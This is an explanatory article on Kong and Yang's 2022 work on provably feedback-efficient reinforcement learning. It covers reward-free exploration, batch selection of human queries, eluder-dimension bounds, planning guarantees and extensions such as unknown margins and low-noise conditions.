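# Kong and Yang's feedback-efficient reinforcement learning through active reward learning

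## What problem do Kong and Yang solve, and what may the agent ask?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying things and collecting rewards. For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for what earns a reward, so people judge the agent's behavior instead, which takes a lot of their time. Kong and Yang (2022), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, proved that a small number of judgments can be enough. Their agent first explores its environment with no rewards. It then asks a person to label a few chosen pairs of situation and action "good" or "bad", and uses the answers to compute a way of acting that is close to the best possible. Under their assumptions, the number of labels doesn't depend on how complicated the environment's workings are or on how close to the best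 the agent has to come.

Dingwen Kong, of Peking University, and Lin F. Yang, of the University of California, Los Angeles, published the work at NeurIPS 2022, one of the main machine learning conferences. Kong and Yang (2023) give the proofs and several extensions in a full version on the preprint server arXiv, dated April 19, 2023.

### States, actions and policies

At every step the agent is in some state s, a description of its situation, and picks an action a. The environment then moves it to a new state s′ with probability P_h(s′ | s, a), where h is the step number. These probabilities depend on the current state and action but not on earlier ones, so this is a Markov decision process. The agent does not know the probabilities at the start. In Kong and Yang's setup, every episode begins in the same state and lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon.

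A state-action pair z = (s, a) at step h has a reward r_h(z), which in their setting is either 0 or 1. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state at every step. Its value is the total reward it collects in an episode, averaged over the randomness of the environment:

V(π) = E[ r_1(s_1, a_1) + r_2(s_2, a_2) + … + r_H(s_H, a_H) ].

With rewards of 0 and 1, a policy's value is the expected number of good actions per episode. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best policy's value. For example, if an episode has 50 steps and ε is 0.5, an ε-optimal policy takes on average at most half a good action fewer per episode than the best policy.

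The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual Markov decision process, in which the environment returns a reward after each action. A video game does this with its score, but most tasks people want a machine to do have no built-in score.

### Why the labels are the scarce part

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot meant to clean a table or scramble an egg. An engineer would have to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula will often produce behavior that scores well but isn't what people wanted. In *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a simulated walker trained on a benchmark's hand-written reward reached the maximum score while walking on one leg, but it walked on both legs after 200 queries to a person.

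Developers of language models now rely on the same idea. They fit a reward model to people's noisy judgments, where earlier work would have used a predefined reward function (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). The labels are still expensive enough to motivate research on choosing which comparisons to ask a person to judge, such as *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026).

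The naive approach is to have a person judge every action as it happens. This requires one query per step, which Christiano and colleagues called "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. To show that far fewer queries might be enough, Kong and Yang cite 2021 results from Lee and colleagues, who used roughly 100 to 1,000 queries for roughly a million environment steps.

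Each query in PEBBLE is a choice between two short clips of behavior, whereas Kong and Yang study good-or-bad labels. On the locomotion benchmarks, Lee and colleagues used 400 to 1,400 queries, which a script answered using the true reward. The researchers themselves answered 50 to 200 queries per behavior to teach behaviors such as a backflip or waving a leg. There were still far fewer queries than steps, and no theorem explained the gap.

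According to Kong and Yang, standard algorithms must observe the reward a number of times that grows with the complexity of the environment and with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. Halving the permitted error therefore quadruples the number of observations. That is tolerable when a game provides the score automatically, but much less so when a person has to look at each case.

### Exploring first, asking afterwards

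The solution starts with an idea from Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent first runs a number of episodes, storing the states and transitions it sees but seeing no rewards. It then receives a reward function, which may be any function, and must compute an ε-optimal policy from the stored data without interacting with the environment again.

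Jin and colleagues remarked that learning the reward function is typically not the statistical obstacle, because an agent that visits every important state-action pair often enough will have seen the rewards. This is right if every visit yields a reward automatically, but if a person has to supply each reward, labelling all those visits demands too much of their attention.

Kong and Yang therefore have the agent ask its questions after exploring and before planning. The agent first explores for K episodes, collecting K state-action pairs for each of the H steps. For each step, it selects a small subset of these pairs and asks the person about only those. The selection rule is central to the algorithm, and the next section explains it. The agent uses the answers to estimate the reward function for that step, then plans a policy from the estimated rewards and stored transitions, without further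 interaction. It chooses all its queries for a step before seeing any answers to them, so the person can label them in one batch. If the person later wants a different task done in the same environment, the agent can reuse the exploration data and needs only new labels.

Active learning, in which a learner chooses the examples it wants labelled, is an old and well-understood way to save labels. But it usually starts from a pool of unlabelled examples that somebody has already collected, which an agent in an unknown environment doesn't have. Some of the state-action pairs whose labels would teach the agent most may be impossible to reach. The agent can reach others only through a precise sequence of actions, and may practically never find them by moving at random. Jin and colleagues point out that a random walk can take exponential time to reach the part of the environment where the rewards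 are. Choosing carefully from a poor pool would not help, since the pool would lack the pairs that distinguish a good policy from a bad one.

The agent can ignore states that are hard to reach under every policy. Suppose that even the policy most likely to reach some state at some step gets there once in a million episodes. A wrong reward for that state at that step then changes the value of any policy by at most one millionth. Jin and colleagues therefore ignore such states and concentrate on covering the rest, which takes many environment steps but no labels.

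### What the person answers

Take one step h and drop the subscript; the agent learns a separate reward function for each step in the same way. When the agent asks about a pair z, the person gives an answer Y, which is 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad". Kong and Yang model the answer as random:

P(Y = 1 | z) = f*(z).

The function f* is the response model. The agent does not know it, and every answer is an independent draw from it, like a fresh toss of a weighted coin. The true reward follows from f* by a simple rule:

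r(z) = 1 if f*(z) > 1/2, and r(z) = 0 if f*(z) ≤ 1/2.

The true reward is whichever answer the person is more likely to give. If the person would call a pair good 70% of the time, the pair counts as good, and the other 30% of answers are noise.

A lot hangs on this rule. Imagine a judge whom a misleading camera angle fools in most cases. Within the model this judge has made no mistake, because the judge's usual answer is what the word "reward" means. One can instead think of the true reward as a separate fact about the world, and then the rule turns into an assumption: for every single pair, the person is right more often than wrong. The mathematics is the same on both readings. On the second, though, the promise of a near-optimal policy holds only for people without systematic errors, and more labels from the same person would do nothing to correct one. (Whether real people answer in this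 way is a matter for a later section.)

The rule also discards how strongly the person approves. A pair that the person calls good 81% of the time and one that they call good 99% of the time both have reward 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

Kong and Yang make two assumptions about f*. One is realizability. The agent considers only a fixed set F of candidate response models, the function class, and f* must be a member of it. In their linear example the candidates have the form

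f(z) = (⟨φ(z), w⟩ + 1) / 2,

where φ is a known recipe that turns a pair into a list of d numbers, w is an unknown list of d weights, and ⟨φ(z), w⟩ is the weighted sum. The agent knows which features of a situation might matter to the person and has to learn how much each one counts. Their other example passes the weighted sum through the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. (The standard preference model that Liu and colleagues describe for language models uses the same curve, applied to the difference between the scores of two responses.) If the person cares about something that φ leaves out, f* may lie outside F, and then the theorem promises nothing.

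The other assumption is a margin. There must be a number Δ > 0 such that

|f*(z) − 1/2| > Δ for every state-action pair z.

The person must not be close to undecided about any pair. In Kong and Yang's example, an expert on an easy task is right at least 80% of the time about every pair, so the probability of "good" is always at least 0.8 or at most 0.2, and Δ is 0.3. For someone who is right only 55% of the time on the hardest pairs, Δ is 0.05. They add that a teacher with a tiny Δ answers almost at random, so nobody would expect much help from one. That seems fair for a teacher who is unsure about everything, but the condition covers every pair, so a single borderline case makes Δ small even for a teacher who is confident about all the others. A later section covers how the number of labels changes without a margin. Not knowing Δ is a smaller problem, since the agent can try 1/2, 1/4, 1/8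 and so on until a check on the learned model succeeds, which adds only a logarithmic factor to the complexity.

### Backflips and grades

Kong and Yang give a robot learning to do a backflip as an example of a task that suits yes-or-no labels. A person watches and gives 1 for a successful flip and 0 for a failure. The example doesn't quite fit the mathematics, in which a query concerns one state and one action, because whether a flip has succeeded depends on what happened over the preceding second or so. *Preference Transformer* (2023) shows experimentally that this can matter. A simulated one-legged robot learned a double backflip when its reward model used the history of the movement, but failed when the reward depended only on the current state and action, presumably because these did not show the number of completed rotations. In principle, one can fix this by including the relevant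 history in the state, but the agent then has a larger environment to explore.

An appendix extends the method to graded answers. The person chooses among 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, so n = 2 gives "bad", "average" and "good". Now f*(z) is the person's average answer, and the true reward is the grade nearest to it. If someone calls a pair "bad" half the time and "good" the other half, its true reward is "average", even though the person never gives that answer. The margin condition now requires f*(z) to be more than Δ away from every boundary between neighboring grades.

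Kong and Yang state that the bound on the number of queries is exactly the same as for yes-or-no labels. The formula is the same, but the boundaries lie only 1/n apart, so Δ has to be smaller than 1/(2n). With eleven grades, from 0 to 1 in tenths, Δ must be below 0.05 however reliable the person is. Finer grading therefore raises the bound by forcing Δ to be smaller.

### The bound

With these definitions in place, the main result is short. With high probability the agent finds an ε-optimal policy, and the number of queries it puts to the person is at most of order

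H · dim(F)² / Δ²,

up to logarithmic factors. The H is there because the agent learns a separate reward function for each step. The quantity dim(F) measures how rich the set of candidate response models is; for the linear and logistic examples it is at most proportional to d, the number of features. Doubling the number of features thus multiplies the bound by about four. Going from the expert with Δ = 0.3 to the teacher with Δ = 0.05 multiplies it by 36. The accuracy ε does not appear, and neither do the number of states or the complexity of the transitions, except so far as a complicated environment calls for a richer F. The formula also has a constant in front that Kong and Yang leave unspecified, so it tells a reader how fast the number of queries grows but gives no actual number to plan with.

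The abstract of the conference version gives the bound as H · dim_R², where dim_R is another name for dim(F). It omits Δ, which Kong and Yang treat as a constant. This is a common convention, but someone who reads only the abstract would not learn that the number of questions depends on how decided the person is. Kong and Yang's abstract on the website of ICML, another machine learning conference, gives H · dim_R, without the square. The theorem in the full version includes both the square and Δ.

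## How does the agent choose its questions, and why are so few enough?

Suppose exploration has given the agent a pool of 1,000 state-action pairs for one step. Of these, 900 are of a common type, 90 of an uncommon type and 10 of a rare type. The person judges all pairs of the same type alike, and the judgment on one type reveals nothing about the others. For each type, the agent must find out whether the probability that the person answers "good" is above or below one half.

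The agent can ask about a type several times and take the majority answer. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws is likely to be from its expected value, limits the chance that the majority of n answers is wrong to exp(−2nΔ²), where Δ is the margin. For the expert with Δ = 0.3, about 26 answers bring this chance below 1%, so the agent can label all 1,000 pairs with 78 questions, 26 for each of the three types. If it drew its questions at random from the pool, only one in a hundred would concern the rare type, and it would need about 2,600 questions to collect 26 answers about that type. For the teacher with Δ = 0.05, it needs about 921 answers per type, or roughly 2,800 chosen questions or 92,000 random ones.

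With a pool of a million pairs in the same proportions, the agent would still need to ask the expert only 78 questions. The number of questions depends on how many unrelated things there are to learn about the expert's judgment and on how noisy the answers are.

This arithmetic assumes that repeated questions get independent answers. The pool has only 10 rare pairs, so asking 26 questions about them means asking about each pair two or three times, and asking 921 means asking about each roughly 92 times. A person who remembers an earlier answer will probably repeat it, which adds no information.

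### Choosing the pairs

Real pools don't come sorted into types, and an answer about one pair usually reveals something about others. Kong and Yang therefore need a general measure of how much the agent could still learn from asking about a pair. They call it the bonus. Let z_1, …, z_{k−1} be the pairs already on the list of questions. The bonus of a pair z in round k is

b_k(z) = the largest value of |f(z) − f′(z)| over all f, f′ in F with Σ_{i<k} (f(z_i) − f′(z_i))² ≤ β².

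The functions f and f′ are two candidate response models that nearly agree on the listed pairs. If every two such models also nearly agree about z, answers about the listed pairs will also settle the answer about z, and the bonus is small. If some two disagree sharply about z, the bonus is large and z is worth asking about. The term β² allows for noise and is of order log(1/δ) + dim(F) · log N, where δ is the permitted probability of failure and N is the number of questions.

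The agent starts with an empty list, computes the bonus of every pair in the pool, and adds the pair with the largest bonus. It then recomputes the bonuses and adds the top pair again, until the list has N entries. A pair can enter the list more than once.

In the three-type pool, after n questions about a type, two candidates that nearly agree on the questions asked so far can differ on that type by at most β/√n (or by 1, if that is smaller). The type with the fewest questions therefore always has the largest bonus, so the agent takes the types in turn and asks as many questions about the 10 rare pairs as about the 900 common ones.

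For the linear response model the bonus has an explicit formula, if one ignores limits on the size of the weights:

b_k(z) = β · √( φ(z)ᵀ A⁻¹ φ(z) ), where A = Σ_{i<k} φ(z_i) φ(z_i)ᵀ.

It is large when the features φ(z) point in a direction that the listed pairs hardly cover.

Once the list is complete, the person labels every entry 0 or 1. The agent then fits a response model f̃ by least squares, choosing the member of F that minimizes the sum of (f(z_i) − Y_i)² over the answers Y_i. Next it rounds f̃ to a nearby function f̂ from a finite set. Every function in F lies within Δ/2 of some member of this set at every pair. Finally, the agent sets the reward of a pair to 1 if f̂ is above 1/2 there and to 0 otherwise. The rounding simplifies the proof, and Kong and Yang believe a more refined analysis could do without it.

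### What one batch gains and costs

The formula for the bonus doesn't depend on the answers, so the agent can choose all its questions in one batch. Its choice is active but not adaptive, which suits the way labelling usually works. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) also fixes its questions beforehand, and calls choosing them as feedback arrives "an unrealistic assumption" when people do the labelling. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) likewise studies comparisons of language-model outputs that a developer selects before any labelling.

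Choosing questions without using earlier answers can require many more questions, though. Suppose a person approves of every robot speed up to some limit and of none above it, and always answers correctly. With 1,000 speeds in the pool, an agent that sees each answer before asking the next question can halve the remaining range every time and find the limit in about 10 questions. An agent that must choose all its questions in advance has to ask about all 1,000 speeds, because only one speed distinguishes each pair of neighboring limits.

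Even without such a sharp limit, the agent asks about pairs whose label is already clear, which an adaptive learner can skip. In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023), cases arrive one at a time, and the learner asks only if it is uncertain enough that the predicted label might be wrong. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Level Set Estimation* (Mason, Camilleri and colleagues, 2021) takes a middle course by asking questions in rounds. After each round, the algorithm sets aside the points that are clearly above or below the threshold and uses the next round for the rest. A person might accept a handful of rounds where waiting for a new question after every answer would be impractical.

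### Measuring the set of candidate models

The number of questions the agent must ask depends on how many times a new state-action pair can have a reward that the earlier answers don't predict. The eluder dimension measures this. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) cites an illustration from Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy, who introduced the measure: how many questions can a politician answer without revealing their true position?

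In the linear response model with two features, suppose the agent knows that the probability of "good" is 0.9 for a pair with features (1, 0) and 0.7 for a pair with features (0, 1). Then a pair with features (0.5, 0.5) must have probability 0.8, and every other pair's probability follows in the same way, so two well-chosen pairs are enough to learn the whole model. With d features the agent needs d pairs, which is why Osband and Van Roy's *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) compares the eluder dimension with the ordinary dimension of a vector space.

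The general definition allows for approximate knowledge. A pair z is ε-independent of a list of earlier pairs if some two functions in F differ by more than ε at z even though the square root of their summed squared differences on the list is at most ε. Here ε is a scale for comparing functions, not the accuracy of the policy. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest list in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every pair is ε′-independent of the pairs before it. For linear models it is of order d · log(1/ε). Kong and Yang divide by log(1/ε) and let ε shrink to zero, which leaves a number of order d.

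They also need to know how many essentially different candidates F contains, because with more candidates, a wrong one is more likely to fit the noisy answers by luck. The covering number at scale ε is the size of the smallest set of functions that includes, for each member of F, a function within ε of it at every pair. With one feature and one weight, both between −1 and 1, the five functions with weights −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8 cover the linear model at scale 0.1. Each further weight multiplies the count, so the logarithm of the covering number grows roughly in proportion to d. Dividing this logarithm by log(1/ε) and again letting ε shrink gives the Kolmogorov dimension. The quantity dim(F) is the larger of the two dimensions.

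### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 concerns a single step h. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated reward equals the true reward for every pair in the pool, and the number of questions is at most of order

(dim(F)² + dim(F) · log(1/δ)) · log²(dim(F)) / Δ².

The size of the pool doesn't appear in this bound. With a larger pool, the agent must search more pairs to find the largest bonus, which takes more computing time but requires no more labels.

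The proof starts with the fitted model's error on the questions themselves. Since f̃ minimizes the squared error, it fits the answers at least as well as the true response model f* does. It can differ from f* only so far as it fits the noise, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how much noise a fixed candidate can fit. Applying this to every function in a finite cover extends the limit to all of F. Kong and Yang conclude in Lemma 1 that, with high probability,

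Σ_{i≤N} (f̃(z_i) − f*(z_i))² ≤ β².

The right-hand side grows only logarithmically with N, so the average squared error per question shrinks almost in proportion to 1/N. Choosing the questions as a batch also helps, because the agent picks them without seeing the answers, so the noise in one answer is independent of the noise in the others.

Lemma 2 limits how often a chosen pair can have a large bonus. Take all chosen pairs with a bonus above some level ε, and sort them in order into groups, placing each pair in the first group of which it is ε-independent. No group can hold more pairs than the eluder dimension, so if there are many such pairs, some pair must depend on many separate groups. But two candidates disagree about this pair by more than ε, and must then have a summed squared difference above ε² on each of those groups. Their total allowance is only β², which leaves room for at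 most β²/ε² groups. The number of chosen pairs with a bonus above ε is therefore at most

(β²/ε² + 1) · (eluder dimension at scale ε).

The sum of the bonuses over all levels grows like dim(F) · √N, up to logarithms, so the average bonus falls like dim(F)/√N. Quadrupling the number of questions therefore roughly halves the average bonus.

The agent always picks the pair with the largest bonus. Bonuses can only fall as the list grows, because every new entry makes it harder for two candidates to count as nearly agreeing. The largest bonus left at the end is therefore no bigger than the average bonus of the pairs picked. Once N is of order dim(F)²/Δ², every pair in the pool has a bonus of at most Δ/2.

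By Lemma 1, f̃ and f* nearly agree on the list, so they differ by at most Δ/2 at every pair in the pool. Rounding f̃ to f̂ adds at most another Δ/2. Since f* is more than Δ away from one half everywhere, f̂ is on the same side of one half as f*, so every label in the pool is correct.

The argument also explains why dim(F) is squared. One factor is the eluder dimension, the number of times a pair can still be surprising. The other comes from β², the number of repetitions needed before noise no longer makes a wrong candidate look better than the right one.

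### Is the number minimal?

Kong and Yang call their query count "minimal" because it doesn't depend on the complexity of the environment or the accuracy of the policy. They don't prove a matching lower bound, which would show that no other method could succeed with fewer queries.

Sekhari and colleagues studied a related problem in which the cases arrive in sequence. They proved that any algorithm that makes few enough mistakes must sometimes ask a number of questions proportional to the star number divided by the squared margin. The star number is the size of the largest set of points where, for each point, some candidate differs from the true model at that point but hardly differs from it at the others. It is 3 in the three-type pool, and for many common classes it is of the same order as the eluder dimension. This result supports the 1/Δ² in Kong and Yang's bound, but for linear models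 it requires only about d/Δ² questions, while their bound is d²/Δ².

At least for linear models, the second factor of d seems avoidable. Mason and colleagues study nearly the same task, finding every point in a pool where an unknown function exceeds a threshold. Their least-squares calculation, combined with a classical theorem on the optimal design of experiments, gives a batch of about d · log(pool size)/Δ² questions. This batch has to protect only against errors at the points in the pool, whereas Kong and Yang guard against every candidate in F. With 100 features and a pool of a million pairs, d² is 10,000 and d times the natural logarithm of the pool size is about 1,400, ignoring constants and other logarithms. Kong and Yang's bound therefore doesn't depend on the pool size, but for many problems its extra factor of d is larger than the logarithm it avoids.

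The question is more open for general classes. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023) gives a similar query bound for comparisons and conjectures that the bound's dependence on the eluder dimension can be improved.

### When dim(F) is not small

This is useful only if dim(F) is modest. Kong and Yang name linear models, generalized linear models (a weighted sum passed through a fixed curve, as in the logistic model) and polynomials of bounded degree as classes with a bounded eluder dimension. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) adds a quite different class, parity functions, which depend on whether the number of selected switches that are on is even or odd. Their eluder dimension is at most the number of switches.

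For the logistic model, "of order d" omits a factor that can be large. The upper bound in Li and colleagues contains the squared ratio between the curve's steepest and flattest slopes. If the model allows probabilities up to about 98%, this factor is about 200, and it grows exponentially as the weighted sum's permitted range widens. When a person is decisive, Δ is large and fewer questions are needed, but the model must include the flat ends of the curve. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, proved that some exponential growth is unavoidable for a version of the measure based on prediction losses, given enough features. However, the constant in their exponent is 1/4300, so this lower bound stays small until the range is in the thousands.

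Neural networks are a much bigger problem. A single ReLU neuron, the basic unit of many networks, computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus an offset and replaces negative results with zero. Some choices of weights and offset make the output zero everywhere except in a small region around one direction. Seeing a zero in a million other directions reveals almost nothing about where this region is. The number of such regions that fit side by side grows exponentially with the number of inputs d, and Li and colleagues use this to show that the eluder dimension is at least (R/4ε)^(d/2), where R limits the size of the weights and offset. For R = 1, ε = 0.025 and 20 inputs, this lower bound is ten billion. Dong, Yang and Ma (2021), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved a similar exponential bound.

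For such a class, Kong and Yang's dim(F) is infinite, so Theorem 1 gives no bound. The agent could still ask about every distinct pair in the pool, but the number of questions would then grow with the pool, which the algorithm was meant to avoid.

Foster and Rakhlin's lecture notes, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), call the eluder dimension potentially "overly pessimistic" and describe a class of single neurons for which a different algorithm does better than this measure suggests. But Dong and colleagues also proved that, for some single neurons with an offset, every algorithm needs exponentially many samples to find the best action. So a person who approves of only one narrow kind of behavior, in a space with many dimensions, is hard to learn from with any method.

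The reward models in Lee and colleagues' PEBBLE were neural networks, and Theorem 1 doesn't explain why they needed so few queries. People's judgments about real tasks are presumably far simpler than the worst case a network could represent, but the eluder dimension of the whole class doesn't reflect that.

A developer could apply the theorem to a neural reward model by freezing the network and learning only the last layer's weights. The frozen part then serves as φ, and the person's judgment must be a linear or logistic function of its outputs. With 4,096 outputs, a common width for a language model, d² is about 17 million even before it is divided by Δ².

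## How do the labels become a near-optimal policy, and why does accuracy cost no extra questions?

Once the person has answered, the agent has, with high probability, the correct label for every state-action pair in its pool. It still needs a policy. That policy can fall short of the best one because the agent is wrong about where its actions lead, or because it has wrong rewards for pairs outside the pool. Kong and Yang bound the two kinds of error separately. Let V(π) be the value of a policy under the true rewards and V̂(π) its value under the learned rewards. If π* is the best policy and π̂ is the agent's, then

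V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ [ max_π V̂(π) − V̂(π̂) ] + |V(π*) − V̂(π*)| + |V(π̂) − V̂(π̂)|.

The part in square brackets is the planning error, which is how far the agent falls short of the best policy for the rewards it has learned. The other two terms are the reward error, which is how much wrong labels distort the values of π* and π̂.

### Exploring without a reward

Before each exploration episode, the agent estimates the transition probabilities from the earlier episodes. In the tabular case, where states and actions are few enough to count one by one, the estimates are frequencies. If an action taken in state s led to s′ in 3 of 10 tries, the estimate is 0.3.

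The agent then plans as if the only thing worth collecting were an exploration bonus b, which is large for pairs it has rarely tried. (The bonus of the previous section measures ignorance of the person's judgment, whereas this one measures ignorance of the environment.) Working backward from the last step, it computes

Q_h(s, a) = (estimated average of V_{h+1} at the next state) + b_h(s, a),

capped at the number of steps left, and V_h(s) is the largest Q_h(s, a) over all actions. For a pair that the agent has tried n times, b is of order H/√n + H²S/n, up to logarithms, where S is the number of states. A pair it has never tried gets the cap. In each state the agent takes the action with the largest Q. Since the values accumulate backward, it will cross ten familiar states to reach an unfamiliar one.

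The value V_1 at the starting state is the total uncertainty the agent can still encounter in one episode. Kong and Yang prove that the planning error is at most a small constant times V_1. The average of V_1 over K episodes falls roughly like 1/√K, because repeated visits make unfamiliar places familiar. Halving the planning error therefore takes about four times as many episodes.

### Planning with the labels

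To plan for the person's task, the agent runs the same backward calculation with the learned reward added and a smaller bonus. It does this K times, once with the transition estimates from the start of each episode, and then picks one of the resulting policies at random. The proof bounds the average error of the K policies, which is the expected error of a random pick. The later policies use more data and are presumably better.

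In the tabular case, wrong labels outside the pool do no harm, because a pair the agent never tried gets the maximum value in planning whether its label is 0 or 1.

Theorem 2 puts these pieces together. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent finds an ε-optimal policy after a number of episodes of order

H⁴SA/ε² + H³S²A/ε,

up to logarithmic factors, where A is the number of actions. The number of queries is at most of order H · dim(F)²/Δ², as before. With 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions and ε = 0.1, the first formula gives a billion episodes, and with ε = 0.05 it gives three billion. Worst-case bounds like this one are usually far too high for any particular environment. But the person answers the same number of questions in both cases.

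### Environments with too many states to count

A robot with a camera hardly ever sees the same image twice, so it can't count visits to each state. For such environments Kong and Yang assume that the transitions are linear in known features:

P_h(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ_h(s′)⟩,

where φ(s, a) is a list of m known numbers and μ_h(s′) is a list of m unknown ones. The final policy will now meet many states that are not in the pool, and Theorem 1 guarantees correct labels only inside it. The learned reward has to generalize.

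For this reason Kong and Yang also require all the numbers in φ and μ to be non-negative. The numbers can then be rescaled into probabilities, and each transition can be treated as two random draws. The first draw picks one of m hidden situations, called latent states, with odds that depend on the current state-action pair. The second picks the next visible state, with odds that depend only on the latent state. Suppose an office robot has three latent states: kitchen, corridor and meeting room. A certain door leads to the kitchen 90% of the time and to the corridor otherwise, and the camera then shows a random image of that place. The kitchen images come from the same distribution however the robot got there. A reward function that is right on a large random sample of them is therefore probably right on nearly all of them.

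By a standard result in learning theory, if a reward function from a set of R candidates is right on all n sampled images, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new images is at most (ln R + ln(1/δ))/n. With a million candidates and δ = 0.01, this bound is 1.8% for 1,000 images and 0.18% for 10,000.

The person answers a fixed number of questions, and those answers determine the labels for the whole pool of 10,000 images. The agent can therefore explore longer and get more correctly labelled images without asking more questions.

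If some features were negative, the latent states would have negative "probabilities", so the images could not be treated as a random sample from any distribution. Kong and Yang's proof needs the condition, but they don't show that the method fails without it.

During exploration, the robot may have turned left every time it stood in front of the fridge, while the best policy for the person's task turns right there. The agent therefore replaces the action in each stored pair with one drawn uniformly at random, and chooses its questions from these new pairs. The person may have to judge an action that the robot never took in that situation, so there is no recording of it to watch. A person can still call driving into a glass door bad without the robot having to do it, but a single motor command halfway through a backflip is much harder to judge without a recording.

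In the linear case, the number of episodes in Theorem 2 is of order

A² · m⁵ · dim(F)³ · H⁴ / ε²,

up to logarithms. The random actions account for A², because any particular action turns up in only one out of A sampled pairs. Doubling the number of transition features multiplies the bound by 32. The bound on queries is the same as in the tabular case and contains neither m nor ε.

### Recorded data and several tasks

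Sometimes the agent can't explore and has only a record of what somebody else did. Kong and Yang handle this for the tabular case, provided that the recorded next states follow the environment's real transition probabilities. The agent asks its questions about the recorded pairs and then plans pessimistically. It subtracts a penalty from the value of rarely recorded pairs, because it has no chance to go and find out more about them. According to Theorem 3, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most

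2H · √(S · log(SAHK/δ)) · E[ Σ_h 1/√(n_h + 1) ],

where n_h is how often the record contains the pair that the best policy visits at step h. What counts is how well the record covers the best policy's own path. If the best policy always passes through a pair that nobody recorded, that pair alone contributes 1 to the sum, and the bound exceeds H, the largest possible shortfall. More answers from the person would not help.

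When the agent can explore and has several tasks to learn, the number of episodes it needs grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of tasks. The number of answers it needs is proportional to the number of tasks, so twenty tasks require about twenty times as many answers as one. The algorithm in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also gathers reusable exploration data before asking for comparisons between trajectories.

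### Where the independence from ε comes from

Under Kong and Yang's rule, the agent needs to know only whether the person's approval rate for a pair is above or below one half. With Δ = 0.3, about 26 answers are enough to determine this with 99% confidence. The reward is then exactly right, so a better policy requires no more answers. If the reward were the approval rate itself, say 0.73, learning it to within 0.1 would take on the order of 100 answers, and to within 0.01 on the order of 10,000.

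In a finite environment, the margin makes the number of questions independent of ε even if the agent chooses its questions naively. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and Δ = 0.3, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 77 answers about each of the 10,000 state-action pairs are enough for all the majorities to be right with 99% probability. That is 770,000 questions per step. The function class F lowers this number by removing its dependence on the number of states. For a linear response model with d = 5 features, d²/Δ² is about 280, before constants and logarithms.

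The number of questions still depends slightly on the target accuracy ε, through the failure probability δ. If the labels are wrong, the policy may lose up to H. Keeping the average loss, failures included, below ε therefore requires a smaller δ as ε shrinks, which adds only a number of questions proportional to log(H/ε).

### Guessing an unknown margin

An agent that doesn't know Δ reruns the whole procedure for each of its guesses Δ′, which start at 1/2 and halve each time. After fitting the response model f̃, it checks whether

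|f̃(z) − 1/2| > Δ′/2 for every pair z in the pool.

By the argument for Theorem 1, f̃ is within Δ′/2 of the true response model everywhere in the pool, even if the guessed margin Δ′ is too high. A fitted value more than Δ′/2 from one half is therefore on the correct side of one half. If every pair in the pool passes this test, the agent keeps the labels. Otherwise, it halves Δ′. Once Δ′ is below the true margin, every pair must pass.

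The inequality is reversed in Kong and Yang's pseudocode for this check (Algorithm 5). As written, the agent rejects a guess if any fitted value is more than Δ′/2 away from one half, so it would keep only models whose fitted values are all within Δ′/2 of one half. The explanation in the text gives the correct direction, though it omits the subtraction of 1/2, and the proof of Theorem 4, the guarantee for this procedure, also requires the correct direction. The reversal is presumably a misprint, but it matters to anyone implementing the algorithm.

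For a true margin of 0.05, the guesses Δ′ go down to 1/32, and the sum of 1/Δ′² over all of them is 1,364, compared with 400 for an agent that knew the margin. Ignoring logarithmic factors, guessing never increases the total by more than a factor of about 5.3.

The check covers only pairs in the pool, so a borderline pair that the agent never encounters does no harm. But a larger pool is more likely to contain borderline pairs.

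### When approval changes gradually

Suppose a person judges where a robot puts down a cup. The person almost always approves if the cup is 30 centimeters from the edge of the table and almost never if it is half a centimeter away, and the approval rate changes smoothly in between. At some distance the rate must be exactly one half, so there is no margin. The same is true of any response model that varies continuously over a connected range of situations that includes both good and bad ones. Kong and Yang's margin therefore requires a gap between the good cases and the bad ones.

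In an appendix they replace the margin with a weaker condition, known as low noise or Tsybakov noise. For every policy, every step and every x > 0,

P( |f*(s_h, a_h) − 1/2| ≤ x ) < c · x^α,

with constants c > 0 and α between 0 and 1. Borderline pairs may now exist, but no policy meets them often. If the approval rates that a policy meets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability on the left is 2x, which corresponds to α = 1.

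The agent then runs the old algorithm with Δ = (cK)^(−1/α). This makes the chance that an explored pair is borderline less than 1/K, so the pool contains only a handful of borderline pairs, and the agent labels all the others correctly. But K grows as 1/ε², so Δ shrinks as ε^(2/α), and the query bound, which contains 1/Δ², grows as ε^(−4/α) (Theorem 5). For α = 1 and ε = 0.1, the factor that depends on ε is 10,000 for queries and only 100 for episodes. Lowering α to 1/2 raises the query factor to 100 million.

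The query bound also depends on the environment again. For α = 1, the tabular bound contains the term H⁸S²A²/ε⁴, which quadruples when the number of states doubles. Because the bound grows at least as fast as K², it no longer guarantees that the person answers fewer questions than there are pairs in the pool.

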